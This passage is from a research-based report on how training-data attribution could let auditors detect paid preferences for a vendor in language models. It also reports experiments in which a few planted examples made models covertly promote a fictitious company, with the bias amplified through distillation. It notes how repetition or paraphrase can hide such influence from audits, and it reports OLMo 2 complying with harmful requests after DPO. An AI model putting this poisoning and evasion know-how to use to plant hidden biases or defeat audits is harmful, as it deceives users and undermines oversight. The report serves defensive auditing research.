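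Chang and colleagues also found that a method that succeeds in a small search can fail in a large one. TRAK, an earlier influence method that also compresses gradients, had done well at finding the sentences that state a fact when the candidates included only 300 wrong sentences. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. (A question scores 1 if a correct sentence ranks first, 1/2 if the first correct one ranks second, and so on.) When they ran TRAK on 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001. Most of the drop came from details of how TRAK computes and scales gradients, and their own method, TrackStar, scored 0.365 in the same search. Still, an auditor has little reason to trust a method that researchers have tested on only a few hundred candidates.

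### Cheaper methods in 2026

By 2026, the size of the model was less of an obstacle than the size of the corpus. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that computes influence scores for models with up to 110 billion weights on four H200 GPUs. One way it saves memory is by sometimes storing a layer's gradient as two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signal at its outputs, which can be multiplied to give the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two tables take up one-sixteenth of the space for a text of 128 tokens, but the saving disappears at 2,048 tokens. The software estimates which form is more efficient for each layer and operation. However, the 110-billion-weight runs scored only 512 texts of 512 tokens each, and C4 is about 600,000 times larger than that.

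*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing gradients for individual training examples. It assigns the examples to overlapping random subsets and, for each subset, learns a small correction to the finished model's predictions that imitates extra training on that subset. It then applies each correction to a question and records how much the answer's loss changes. Finally, it searches for a small set of examples that could explain all the changes.

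This took 9.9 hours for 500 questions on one H100 GPU, using a model with 1.38 billion weights trained on 18.2 billion tokens. Dagli and colleagues estimate from partial runs that the same job would take 52 hours with LoGRA, which compresses gradients, and 116 hours with AirRep, which compares texts using a trained encoder.

STRIDE gets much of its speed from assuming that only a few examples matter for each answer. This would be a poor assumption if a vendor had paid for slight extra weight on hundreds of pages. Dagli and colleagues use the rule that finding k important examples among n takes about k ln(n/k) subsets. For 50 examples among 11.4 million, that is about 617, and they used 1,000. For 500 examples, it would be about 5,000. In their pretraining tests, the median question had only 53 to 56 examples with a score above zero. If Tallybrook's influence came from 500 pages, the method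 would give most of them a score of zero.

Trajectory-based methods instead work through the training run step by step. They estimate how leaving one example out of one step would have changed the model, then carry that change forward to the end of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that a major source of error was a wrong assumption about the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight.

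Correcting this brought the scores closer to the results of actual retraining. For a Llama model with about one billion weights, the rank correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. In tests on small image classifiers, the ranking also got worse the more training followed the example. If this holds for language models, documents from early in pretraining will be the hardest to attribute. Liu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.845 for the corrected method on GPT-2, but that training run lasted only 16 steps.

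### Two ways to score accuracy

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well attribution scores predict the effect of changing the training data. Researchers train the same model many times, each time on a different random subset of the corpus. Write s(z) for the attribution score of document z on some question. For a subset S, the prediction is

g(S) = the sum of s(z) over all documents z in S.

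The LDS compares g(S) with f(S), the loss on the answer in the model trained on S. It is the rank correlation between g and f across all the subsets, averaged over many questions. It is 1 if the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, note that the LDS takes hundreds of training runs, which makes it infeasible for large models. Chang and colleagues didn't compute it because even one pretraining run is expensive. Dagli and colleagues did use it for pretraining, on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights. STRIDE had the best LDS at every size, but only 0.16 to 0.18. At 1.38 billion weights it scored 0.167, compared with 0.114 for LoGRA. A rank correlation of 0.167 means the predictions account for about 3% of the variation in the ranks. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since reruns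 on the same data also give different models.

Even a high LDS would be only indirect evidence that a method can detect a paid preference. If each subset is a random half of the corpus, nearly all of them contain between 225 and 275 of a vendor's 500 pages. Every test model would have trained on many of the pages, so the LDS provides little information about the effect of removing all of them.

The other common test is retrieval of known sources. Researchers choose or create documents that state a fact, ask the model about it, and check whether the method ranks those documents near the top. This usually requires only one trained model, so it takes much less compute.

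*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), a Microsoft paper, tests attribution with 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. The researchers used language models to write the articles, then trained nine open models on them, each with about 1 to 8 billion weights. To make keyword matching less useful, they added "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or alter the facts needed for the answer. Their best ranker put a valid source in its top ten 52.2% of the time on average, against 37.3% for the best ordinary search method. It reached 77.2% on plainly worded questions but only 17.7% on indirect ones. A baker who asks for accounting software without naming a vendor may be closer to the indirect case.

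Li and colleagues trained this ranker on answers whose sources they already knew. An auditor of a commercial model wouldn't normally have such answers. They also caution that a high rank doesn't prove a document caused the answer. The ranker measures how well a document supports an answer, so a page the model never trained on could also score highly.

Chang and colleagues found a gap between support and influence in their smaller test, and found it again when they searched all of C4. They used the same one-step training test to compare TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a search model that compares texts by meaning.

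| Method | Supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, so an auditor who wanted readable evidence would choose it. An auditor looking for causes would choose TrackStar, because the passages it found had more than twice the effect on the model.

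That choice could be wrong for another model, though. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, ran a similar one-step test on a small model they had trained on Wikipedia. Training on BM25's top ten texts changed the probability of a generated sentence by 57%, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's texts and 8.8% for random ones. This reverses the order of the methods, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because this test left out TrackStar's correction for what the questions have in common and counted rises and falls in probability alike.

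A method can also have the best LDS and fail the one-step test, as STRIDE did. Training on its top examples had little more effect than training on random ones, and at two of the four model sizes the sign of the difference depended on how many examples Dagli and colleagues used.

Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best on every task, and simple baselines sometimes did as well as attribution. The toxicity task had fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. Performance fell substantially when the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples. A brand audit could have the same problem if honest reviews resemble paid ones. Before relying on a method, an auditor would have to test it on a brand preference planted in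 a similar model, because good results on another task are weak evidence that it will work.

### Five hundred pages, eight times each

Suppose that Tallybrook has 500 pages in the corpus and pays the developer to train on each of them 8 times instead of once. Without the deal, the model would recommend Tallybrook in 20% of its answers. The odds are then 1 to 4, and the log-odds are ln(0.25), or about −1.39. Suppose also that each extra copy of a page adds 0.0002 to the log-odds. The 500 pages have 7 extra copies each, so the total is

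500 × 7 × 0.0002 = 0.7.

The log-odds rise to about −0.69, or a recommendation rate of about 33%, which is a big commercial gain. An auditor who could compare the models with and without the deal would need only about 85 conversations with each to find a difference of two standard errors.

Now suppose the auditor tests one page at a time. Removing the 7 extra copies of a single page lowers the log-odds by 0.0014 and the recommendation rate by about 0.03 percentage points. The auditor would need about 18 million conversations with each model for that difference to reach two standard errors. With access to the weights, the auditor could avoid this sampling error by computing the probabilities directly, but random variation between training runs would probably still be much larger than the effect. The auditor could therefore clear every page even though together they had raised the rate by two-thirds.

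The addition assumes a linear effect, meaning that each copy adds the same amount whatever else the model has read, which may not be true of real training. If the first extra copy of each page added 0.0002 and each further copy added half as much as the one before, the total would be only about 0.2 and the recommendation rate would be 23%.

The pages could also substitute for one another. Suppose any 100 of them were enough to produce the full preference. Removing one page would change nothing, because the other 499 would still produce it. All 500 leave-one-out effects would be zero, and so would their sum, but removing all the pages would eliminate the whole preference. The auditor would miss the effect even with perfect leave-one-out measurements.

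### Why repetition can lower a score

The influence-function formula has no term for how many times the model trained on a document. The score depends on the document's text, the question and answer, the final weights and the curvature. Repetition can change the weights and the curvature, but an auditor can't infer the number of copies from the score. Chang and colleagues trained their model on C4 twice, and their index contains one entry per passage. It would still contain one entry for a passage they had trained on eight times.

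If the developer put eight exact copies of a page into the corpus, an auditor who scored the whole corpus would get eight identical scores, but a search for duplicates would find the copies with less computation. Trajectory-based methods can give a page a separate score for each time the model trained on it, because they remove an example from one training step at a time. They do this by replaying the developer's training log, and anyone who has that log can count how many times the model trained on the page.

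Repetition can even make a score smaller. When the model predicts a word with probability p, the usual loss is −log p, and its gradient is −∇p/p. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare this with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient is −∇p/(p(1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds.

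Suppose a page contains the sentence "For small shops, we recommend Tallybrook". After training on the page once, the model gives the last word a probability p of 10%, and after training on it eight times, 90%. The factor 1 − p has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. All else equal, that word now contributes one-ninth as much to the page's score, although the page has influenced the model more. Scaling the page's gradient to length one doesn't solve this, because words the model still predicts badly, such as a customer's name or an invoice number, then make up most of the gradient.

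Chang and colleagues saw a possible sign of this effect in C4. For facts that appear in more than 10,000 passages, TrackStar's top results included fewer supporting passages than for less common facts. They suggest that the model learned the common facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training, though flaws in the list of facts also contributed.

Dagli and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They copied maths problems 100 times into the fine-tuning data of a small model. The resulting models solved 82% to 90% of the copied problems but only 10% to 12% of the others, so the copies had an effect. For one of these models, they asked it 45 of the copied problems and used LoGRA to score how much each problem's copies influenced the answer. Fifteen problems scored near the very top of the training data. Another 18 scored close to zero, and 12 had large negative scores,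 which would normally mean that the copies made the right answer less likely. An auditor who checked only the highest-scoring training data would have missed two-thirds of the 45 problems.

AirRep did much better at finding the copies. It found 90% of the copied problems that the model had memorized and 94% of those it hadn't. But it was recognizing identical text, whether or not the text had affected the model, so it is less useful as evidence.

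A developer could also train on many rewrites of the same message instead of exact copies. Yu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model on 50 invented functions, each with a constant output. They described each function in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. When there were N documents per function, they measured what share of a function's N documents appeared in the attribution method's top N results. Choosing at random would find 2%. TRAK found about 90% when there was one document per function, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC, the refined version of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

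The researchers attribute much of the failure to averaging over whole documents, which dilutes the signal from the few words that carry the fact. They used the log-odds gradient instead of the usual one and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, these changes raised the share of the right documents found by between 35 and 72 percentage points. In a separate test on real facts, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 8% when the documents were ranked with TRAK's usual scores and by 40% when they were ranked with the log-odds gradient.

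An auditor should probably use the log-odds gradient, a simple change that helped in both tests. It makes well-learned pages easier to find, but it doesn't show how many times the model trained on them. Finding the pages may be the easy part. BM25 did well throughout the experiment because each function had a distinctive name, and most brands have one too.

### Scoring a vendor's pages together

Since a keyword search or a list of web addresses can identify most of Tallybrook's pages, an auditor can treat them as one group and estimate their combined effect. Let sᵢ be the estimated effect of one reading of page i on the log-odds of recommending Tallybrook, and mᵢ the number of times the model trained on that page. If the effects add up, the part due to the extra readings is

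(m₁ − 1)s₁ + (m₂ − 1)s₂ + … + (m₅₀₀ − 1)s₅₀₀.

With sᵢ = 0.0002 and mᵢ = 8 for every page, this gives 0.7 again. The auditor has to find each mᵢ separately, from the corpus or the developer's records. The scores also have to be in real units, which rules out methods that scale every gradient to length one.

Grouping also reduces random error relative to the effect. Suppose each page's extra readings have an estimated effect of 0.0014, with a random error of 0.01. For a single page, the error is about seven times as large as the effect. Over 500 pages, the effects add up to 0.7, while independent errors partly cancel and leave a total error of about 0.22. But errors that the pages share don't cancel. If a method overrates any page that contains the brand's name, all 500 scores will be too high. The auditor could check for this by scoring rival vendors' pages in the same way, each for its own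 brand.

Grouping documents by source depends on good records of where each one came from. Tallybrook's material might appear on its own website, on mirror sites and in sponsored articles elsewhere. If the corpus has no source labels or the developer has removed web addresses, the auditor has to rebuild the groups from the text. Groups that are too broad can also hide the effect, because a review site may contain some articles that favour Tallybrook and others that favour Ledgerby.

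Even with the right group, the sum of the document scores is only an estimate. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that it doesn't give the effect of the group. They also point out that the effect of removing a document and the effect of changing its weight must be estimated separately. This matters for Tallybrook because most tests of attribution remove documents completely.

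Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues in which document scores poorly predicted the effect of removing documents. The experiment scored the training documents of a 160-million-weight model for their influence on toxic answers. Removing the top-ranked 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Keeping the documents but discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens worked much better, cutting toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. In a brand audit, the right unit might likewise be the few sentences that recommend the vendor.

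Retraining with the pages at their ordinary weight would measure their combined effect without adding up scores. For pretraining data, this might only be practical as a short trial from a late checkpoint, which could miss any effect the pages had earlier in training.

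## Tracing a behaviour of OLMo 2 to its preference data and its sources

Later training stages such as DPO, unlike pretraining, are small enough for researchers to repeat in full. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, comes from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting AI models. It traces a harmful behaviour of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, to some of the preference pairs in its DPO data. When Xiao and Aranguri removed those pairs and repeated DPO, most of the behaviour disappeared. Nobody had planted this behaviour as a test, so the result is probably the best evidence so far that attribution can work on a real model.

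### A behaviour that appeared during DPO

Ai2 published OLMo 2's training data and its checkpoints from before DPO (the SFT checkpoint) and after DPO (the DPO checkpoint). In the version with 7 billion weights, both checkpoints refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT checkpoint still always refused, but the DPO checkpoint complied 95% of the time.

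Xiao and Aranguri collected 120 harmful requests with such formatting instructions from a public set of real chatbot conversations. The share of harmful answers rose sharply from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, and the effect was stronger in the version with 32 billion weights. Without the formatting instructions, both checkpoints mostly refused.

### From two checkpoints to a ranked list

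The method compares how DPO changed the model's answers with what each preference pair rewarded. It does this using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

To find prompts that showed the behaviour clearly, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions from a pool of 12. Both checkpoints answered each request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without. The researchers kept the 150 requests for which only the DPO checkpoint gave harmful answers, and only with the instructions.

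For each of these requests, they ran both checkpoints' answers through the SFT checkpoint and averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens in the answer. Call that average a(answer). The behaviour vector is

b = average over the 150 requests of [a(DPO checkpoint's answer) − a(SFT checkpoint's answer)].

A vector like this is called a probe, meaning a direction in the activations that represents a behaviour. To test the vector, the researchers added b to the SFT checkpoint's activations while it generated text. The model then complied with many more harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction, so the vector had captured that specific behaviour.

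Each preference pair gets a vector of its own,

d = a(accepted answer) − a(rejected answer),

and its score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

score = (b · d) / (|b| |d|).

A score near 1 means that the pair rewards the same change that DPO made, a score near 0 that it rewards something unrelated, and a negative score that it rewards the opposite. The scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In one of the five highest-scoring pairs, the prompt was a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The accepted answer was the poem, and the rejected answer was a refusal. The dataset also rewarded refusals, which were the accepted answers in the five lowest-scoring pairs.

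All the activations come from the SFT checkpoint. The DPO checkpoint only has to supply answers, so an auditor would need the SFT weights but only black-box access to the DPO model.

### Removing the pairs and training again

A high score is only a prediction that a pair contributes to the behaviour, so Xiao and Aranguri tested it by removing the highest-scoring pairs from the 378,000 in the dataset and repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Removing the top 30,000, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. The new model did about as well as the original at maths and following instructions, though it refused slightly more harmless requests.

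They compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One used a language model to judge how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one, and the other used LESS, a gradient-based influence method. The probe did best when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both other methods did better than the probe at the smallest removal size. A vendor might pay for only a few thousand pairs, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the probe is the best choice.

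Scoring the dataset with the probe cost $30 (about 12 hours on one H100 GPU), compared with $320 (128 hours) for LESS and $500 in fees for the language-model judge. The $30 excludes the cost of finding the 150 requests, which involved generating about 3.2 million answers (8,000 requests, two checkpoints, with and without instructions, 100 times each) and scoring them with another model. LESS used the same 150 requests, but the judge didn't need them. An auditor who already had good test questions about a brand could skip most of this work.

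The researchers also swapped the labels on the top 30,000 pairs, so that DPO would reward the answer it had penalised. This cut harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in maths performance. Swapping should have a larger effect than removal, because removing a pair that pushes the model towards compliance only takes away that push, while swapping its labels also adds a push in the opposite direction.

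For an auditor, though, the 63% is better evidence of cause than the 78%. Training a model to refuse thousands of harmful requests would probably make it refuse more, regardless of why it had complied before. Similarly, swapping the labels on pairs where Tallybrook won would lower Tallybrook's share of recommendations even if the preference had come from pretraining.

### Four of the twenty sources

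The answers in OLMo 2's preference data came from 20 language models. For each prompt, Ai2 had several of them write an answer, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. Ai2 used the highest-graded answer as the accepted one and drew the rejected one at random from the rest.

Xiao and Aranguri asked whether some of the 20 models contributed more to the harmful answers than others. They calculated what percentage of each model's accepted answers were in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair in which either answer came from one of the four models with the highest percentages. When they repeated DPO without those pairs, harmful answers fell by 84%, with no significant loss in maths performance.

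Dropping four of the 20 models was a much blunter change than removing 30,000 pairs. If the models had been equally common, it would have removed about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 139,000. Some of the improvement may come from training on less preference data, so an auditor would want to compare the result with that of dropping four other models that supplied about as much.

Still, the source is often the right thing to test for paid influence. Tallybrook would be more likely to pay for a batch of data than for one document. The batch might be a set of example answers from a contractor, a licensed archive or a few thousand preference pairs from a data company. Removing the whole batch tests the combined effect of its items, which one-at-a-time tests can miss, as with Tallybrook's 500 pages. With 20 suppliers, an auditor could skip the scoring and rerun DPO 20 times, leaving out a different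 supplier each time. Unlike a web page, a supplier also has contracts and invoices that an investigator can ask for.

A source can also cause a behaviour that persists after its most suspicious examples are removed. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) studied why some Gemini models express doubt that the year is 2026 when they summarise documents from that year. The researchers fine-tuned a Gemini model that had not yet been through SFT on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. The behaviour persisted when another Gemini model had written the answers, but not when they used the original answers, which came from other companies' models. For 734 of the prompts, either the Gemini answer or the original one mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to those prompts with the original ones removed the behaviour. Dropping the prompts had almost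 no effect, because the remaining Gemini answers were enough to bring the behaviour back.

If an auditor deleted every example that mentioned Tallybrook, repeated the training and found the preference unchanged, they might therefore clear a supplier whose other examples were still causing it. However, the replacement result has the same weakness as swapping labels, because the new answers also train the model, so a large effect doesn't show how much the old answers contributed.

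The OLMo 2 result also shows that an auditor could easily name the wrong supplier. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs in four ways, using two versions each of the probe and the language-model judge, and each ranking led to a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a probe that compared each pair with the 150 requests one at a time and kept the best match. Removing a set of sources can therefore reduce a behaviour without showing that every source in the set was at fault.

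The grading could also have caused the behaviour, not just the 20 models. A compliant answer became the accepted one only because GPT-4o gave it the highest grade. If a developer took money to add a line favouring Tallybrook to the grading rubric, training on the pairs would still produce the preference even if every supplier was innocent.

### Looking for a preference for Tallybrook

An auditor could adapt the method to a vendor preference as follows:

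1. Ask both checkpoints a few thousand varied questions about accounting software, and keep those for which only the DPO checkpoint recommends Tallybrook.
2. Build the behaviour vector from the two checkpoints' answers to those questions.
3. Add the vector to the SFT checkpoint's activations, and check that it recommends Tallybrook more often without changing in other ways.
4. Score every preference pair, and work out how many of each supplier's accepted answers rank near the top.
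5. Repeat DPO without the leading supplier's pairs, then again without an equally large random set, and compare how often the two models recommend Tallybrook.

If both checkpoints recommend Tallybrook equally often, DPO didn't create the preference, and the auditor has to look at an earlier stage.

DPO usually changes many things at once, which could mislead the auditor. Suppose activations had only two numbers, one for how strongly an answer favours Tallybrook and one for its length. If DPO raised the first by 3 and the second by 4, the behaviour vector would be (3, 4). A pair that rewards only a Tallybrook recommendation, with the vector (1, 0), would score 3/5. A pair that rewards only a longer answer, with the vector (0, 1), would score 4/5 and rank higher. The auditor could fix this by measuring how DPO changed answers to unrelated questions, here (0, 4), and subtracting that from the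 behaviour vector. This would leave (3, 0), and the two pairs would then score 1 and 0.

A brand may also be harder to capture than a refusal. A refusal differs from a compliant answer in almost every word, so averaging over the whole answer preserves the difference, whereas two answers that recommend different vendors might differ in only three tokens out of 200. Later tokens can carry some information about the vendor named, but the signal would probably be weaker than for a refusal. Measuring how much weaker would require a test on a planted brand.

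The auditor must also already know which behaviour to look for, and must have the checkpoints from before and after the relevant stage and the full dataset for that stage. Obtaining the dataset is a serious obstacle even for models with public weights. Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI note that most such models, including DeepSeek and Llama, come without their training data.

The requirement to know the behaviour may be easier to relax. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a later Goodfire paper, predicted what DPO would teach a model before the training was run. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in accepted answers than in rejected ones. The answers came from Dolci,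 a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models.

When Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO, their predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed, and 58% of the variation in changes that depended on the type of prompt. They suggest the second figure is lower partly because many prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. In Dolci, 0.1% is about 260 pairs, so a vendor that paid for a few hundred pairs might have very little effect on the model.

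The model did sometimes learn narrow behaviours from the preference data, though. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a cluster of fan-fiction requests in which characters relax in a pond and kill the fish by passing gas. The accepted answers included the scene in vivid detail and the rejected ones were refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such scenes enthusiastically. No one would have thought to test for this. A preference for one vendor in answers to small bakeries could be just as narrow, and an auditor could use this kind of search to choose which brands to test.

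### Scoring influence on a concept

The probe skips gradients altogether. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the gradients but change what they measure. An ordinary influence score is tied to one particular answer, so it tends to favour training text with similar wording. Concept Influence instead estimates a training example's effect on a direction v in the activations that stands for a concept. For a test question and answer q, the strength of the concept is

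c(q) = v · a(q),

and the influence of a training example z is

I(z) = −∇c(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The rest of the formula is unchanged. Because of the minus sign, a positive score means that upweighting z would strengthen the concept.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on offensive and extreme opinions and, in one test, asked it how to get revenge. Its answer recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The ordinary influence function traced the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", traced it to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

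This could help keep datelines and directory entries from crowding the top of the list when an auditor searches for a name. The auditor could build v from the difference between answers that recommend Tallybrook and answers that only mention it. Kowal and colleagues tested character traits such as "evil" and flattery, so whether the approach works for a brand is an open question.

They also show how the probe relates to influence functions. If one ignores the curvature H and the layers between the weights and the activations, Concept Influence reduces to roughly

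v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)].

Xiao and Aranguri's score has nearly the same form, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. The version with the model's own answer is useful for SFT, where examples have no rejected answer. A simpler version, called a vector filter, drops the second term and uses v · a(training answer).

The simpler versions are much faster. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the version with the model's own answer took 142, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. The last two figures don't include the time needed to estimate H.

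Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half had flaws such as dangerous medical advice or maths mistakes. They then retrained without the highest-scoring examples. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The simpler versions did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but much worse when it didn't. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the maths mistakes that had made a model more "evil". An auditor could use a fast probe to find examples that openly promote Tallybrook, but would need gradients to look for a cause in unrelated text.

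### When extra weight changes little

These experiments mostly removed data, whereas Tallybrook would pay for its data to count for more. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both changes in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the SFT examples for each of four open models, mainly to see what affected whether a model admits that it can't answer a question. They then retrained the models with those examples removed or counted twice, and compared the results with those from making the same change to random examples.

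Removing or upweighting the chosen examples had weak and inconsistent effects. It often did no better than changing random ones, and sometimes the behaviour moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Using other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

The researchers then kept the questions in the chosen examples but rewrote the responses. Models trained on responses that declined to answer admitted ignorance more often, and models trained on responses that answered anyway admitted it less often. These effects were larger and lasted longer through training than those from rewriting random examples. Influence functions had therefore identified examples whose content affected the behaviour, even though changing the weight of those examples had little effect.

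Luo and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2's refusal of harmful requests. These are the scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which the unmodified model scored 0.841 and higher is better:

| Change to the examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Removed | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
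| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Counting examples twice slightly lowered the refusal score when the examples should have strengthened refusal, and slightly raised it when they should have weakened refusal. Rewriting the responses to comply had a far larger effect, especially on the examples that the influence function had linked to refusal.

Rewriting an example changes the direction in which it moves the model's weights. Doubling the example's weight in training only reinforces the same response, and the model may already have learned most of what it can from that response. Rewriting gives the model something new to learn, so the success of rewriting isn't evidence that the original responses caused the behaviour.

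Given this result, a high influence score is poor evidence that extra weight on an example changed the model. But if modest upweighting of ordinary SFT examples does so little, vendors would also have little reason to buy it. A vendor would get more from paying for new answers that recommend it, and an auditor could read those answers in the dataset. Upweighting may have more effect in pretraining, where a model may see a page about an obscure vendor only once at normal weight and have much more left to learn from it.

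Other evidence suggests that refusal, the behaviour in the OLMo 2 case, is unusually easy to trace. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked highest, including a variant of Xiao and Aranguri's method. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing random examples, but refusal was the exception.

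One of the other behaviours was telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase, yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples did not reduce the behaviour. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the seven behaviours to some extent. Rosser and Lee suspect that many of them were already in the model and that almost any SFT data would have brought them out. Some brand preferences may have the same origin, since a few arose in OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 with almost no data about the brands.

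Influence functions work better when the relevant data is concentrated in a small dataset. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were harmful. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each comparison, so the differences are unlikely to be noise from a single run.

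The rankings also depended on the model. Paulo and colleagues found that removing training examples generally affected OLMo 3 less when they chose the examples using scores from Qwen or Llama models rather than OLMo 3's own scores. On some datasets, the scores from two models were negatively correlated. An auditor who had a developer's data but not its model weights could compute scores on an open model, but those scores might rank the wrong examples highest.

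## A planted advertiser: the "Gibble" experiments

The behaviours that researchers traced in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, such as refusing harmful requests, are not much like advertising. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) added promotion of a fictitious company, Gibble, to one model's training data, then trained a second model on the first one's answers. Both models promoted Gibble to users who hadn't asked about it.

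### From 25 examples to two models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make small models that are cheaper to run and keep much of a larger model's ability. In the main experiment, the teacher was Gemma2-9B, an open Google model with about 9 billion weights, and the student was the smaller Gemma2-2B. The researchers fine-tuned the teacher on 10,000 example answers from 20 kinds of task. The teacher then answered 5,000 prompts from 10 other kinds of task, and the student trained on those answers.

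Developers often buy example answers from vendors, who hire many remote workers. The imagined attacker is a company like Gibble, which could pay a few of these workers to slip its promotions into their answers. The attacker can add examples to the teacher's data but can't control the rest of the teacher's training or any of the student's.

In the targeted version, the aim was to have the models promote Gibble only when they summarised product reviews. This took 25 planted examples, or 0.25% of the teacher's data. In the untargeted version, the aim was to promote Gibble in as many tasks as possible, and the researchers planted 50. These are the shares of test answers that promoted Gibble, averaged over three runs:

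| Planted examples | Test questions | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (targeted) | Product review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25 (targeted) | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| 50 (untargeted) | Tasks used in distillation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 (untargeted) | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

Without the planted examples, neither model ever promoted Gibble. The rise from 69.4% to 76.9% is within the error ranges, but the student also promoted Gibble more often than the teacher in all three other pairs of models. On new tasks, the student promoted Gibble 6 times as often as the teacher in the main experiment and up to 29 times as often in the other pairs. The 29-fold increase (from 1.6% to 46.8%) partly reflects how rarely that teacher promoted Gibble on new tasks.

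The increase is less surprising given the number of advertisements in each model's training data. If the teacher promotes Gibble in 69.2% of its answers, about 3,460 of the student's 5,000 training examples contain an advertisement, compared with only 50 of the teacher's 10,000. In the targeted version, about 347 of the 500 review summaries would promote Gibble, which is 7% of the student's data, compared with 0.25% of the teacher's.

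Gibble was an easy case in one respect, because a fictional company has no rivals or reputation in the rest of the training data. But the method also worked without a brand name, which would leave an auditor with no single name to search for. In another test, the researchers planted examples that suggested a meat dish when summarising recipe reviews. The teacher then suggested one in 46.8% of its answers and the student in 72.4%.

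A few examples don't always work this well. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) planted 10 examples among 1,000 to make 12 open models mention a particular year, animal, place or person when writing poems. In the setting that worked best for each model, 11 of the 12 did so more than 70% of the time, but the average over all settings was 38.8%. Larger models weren't consistently harder or easier to influence.

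### What the filters missed

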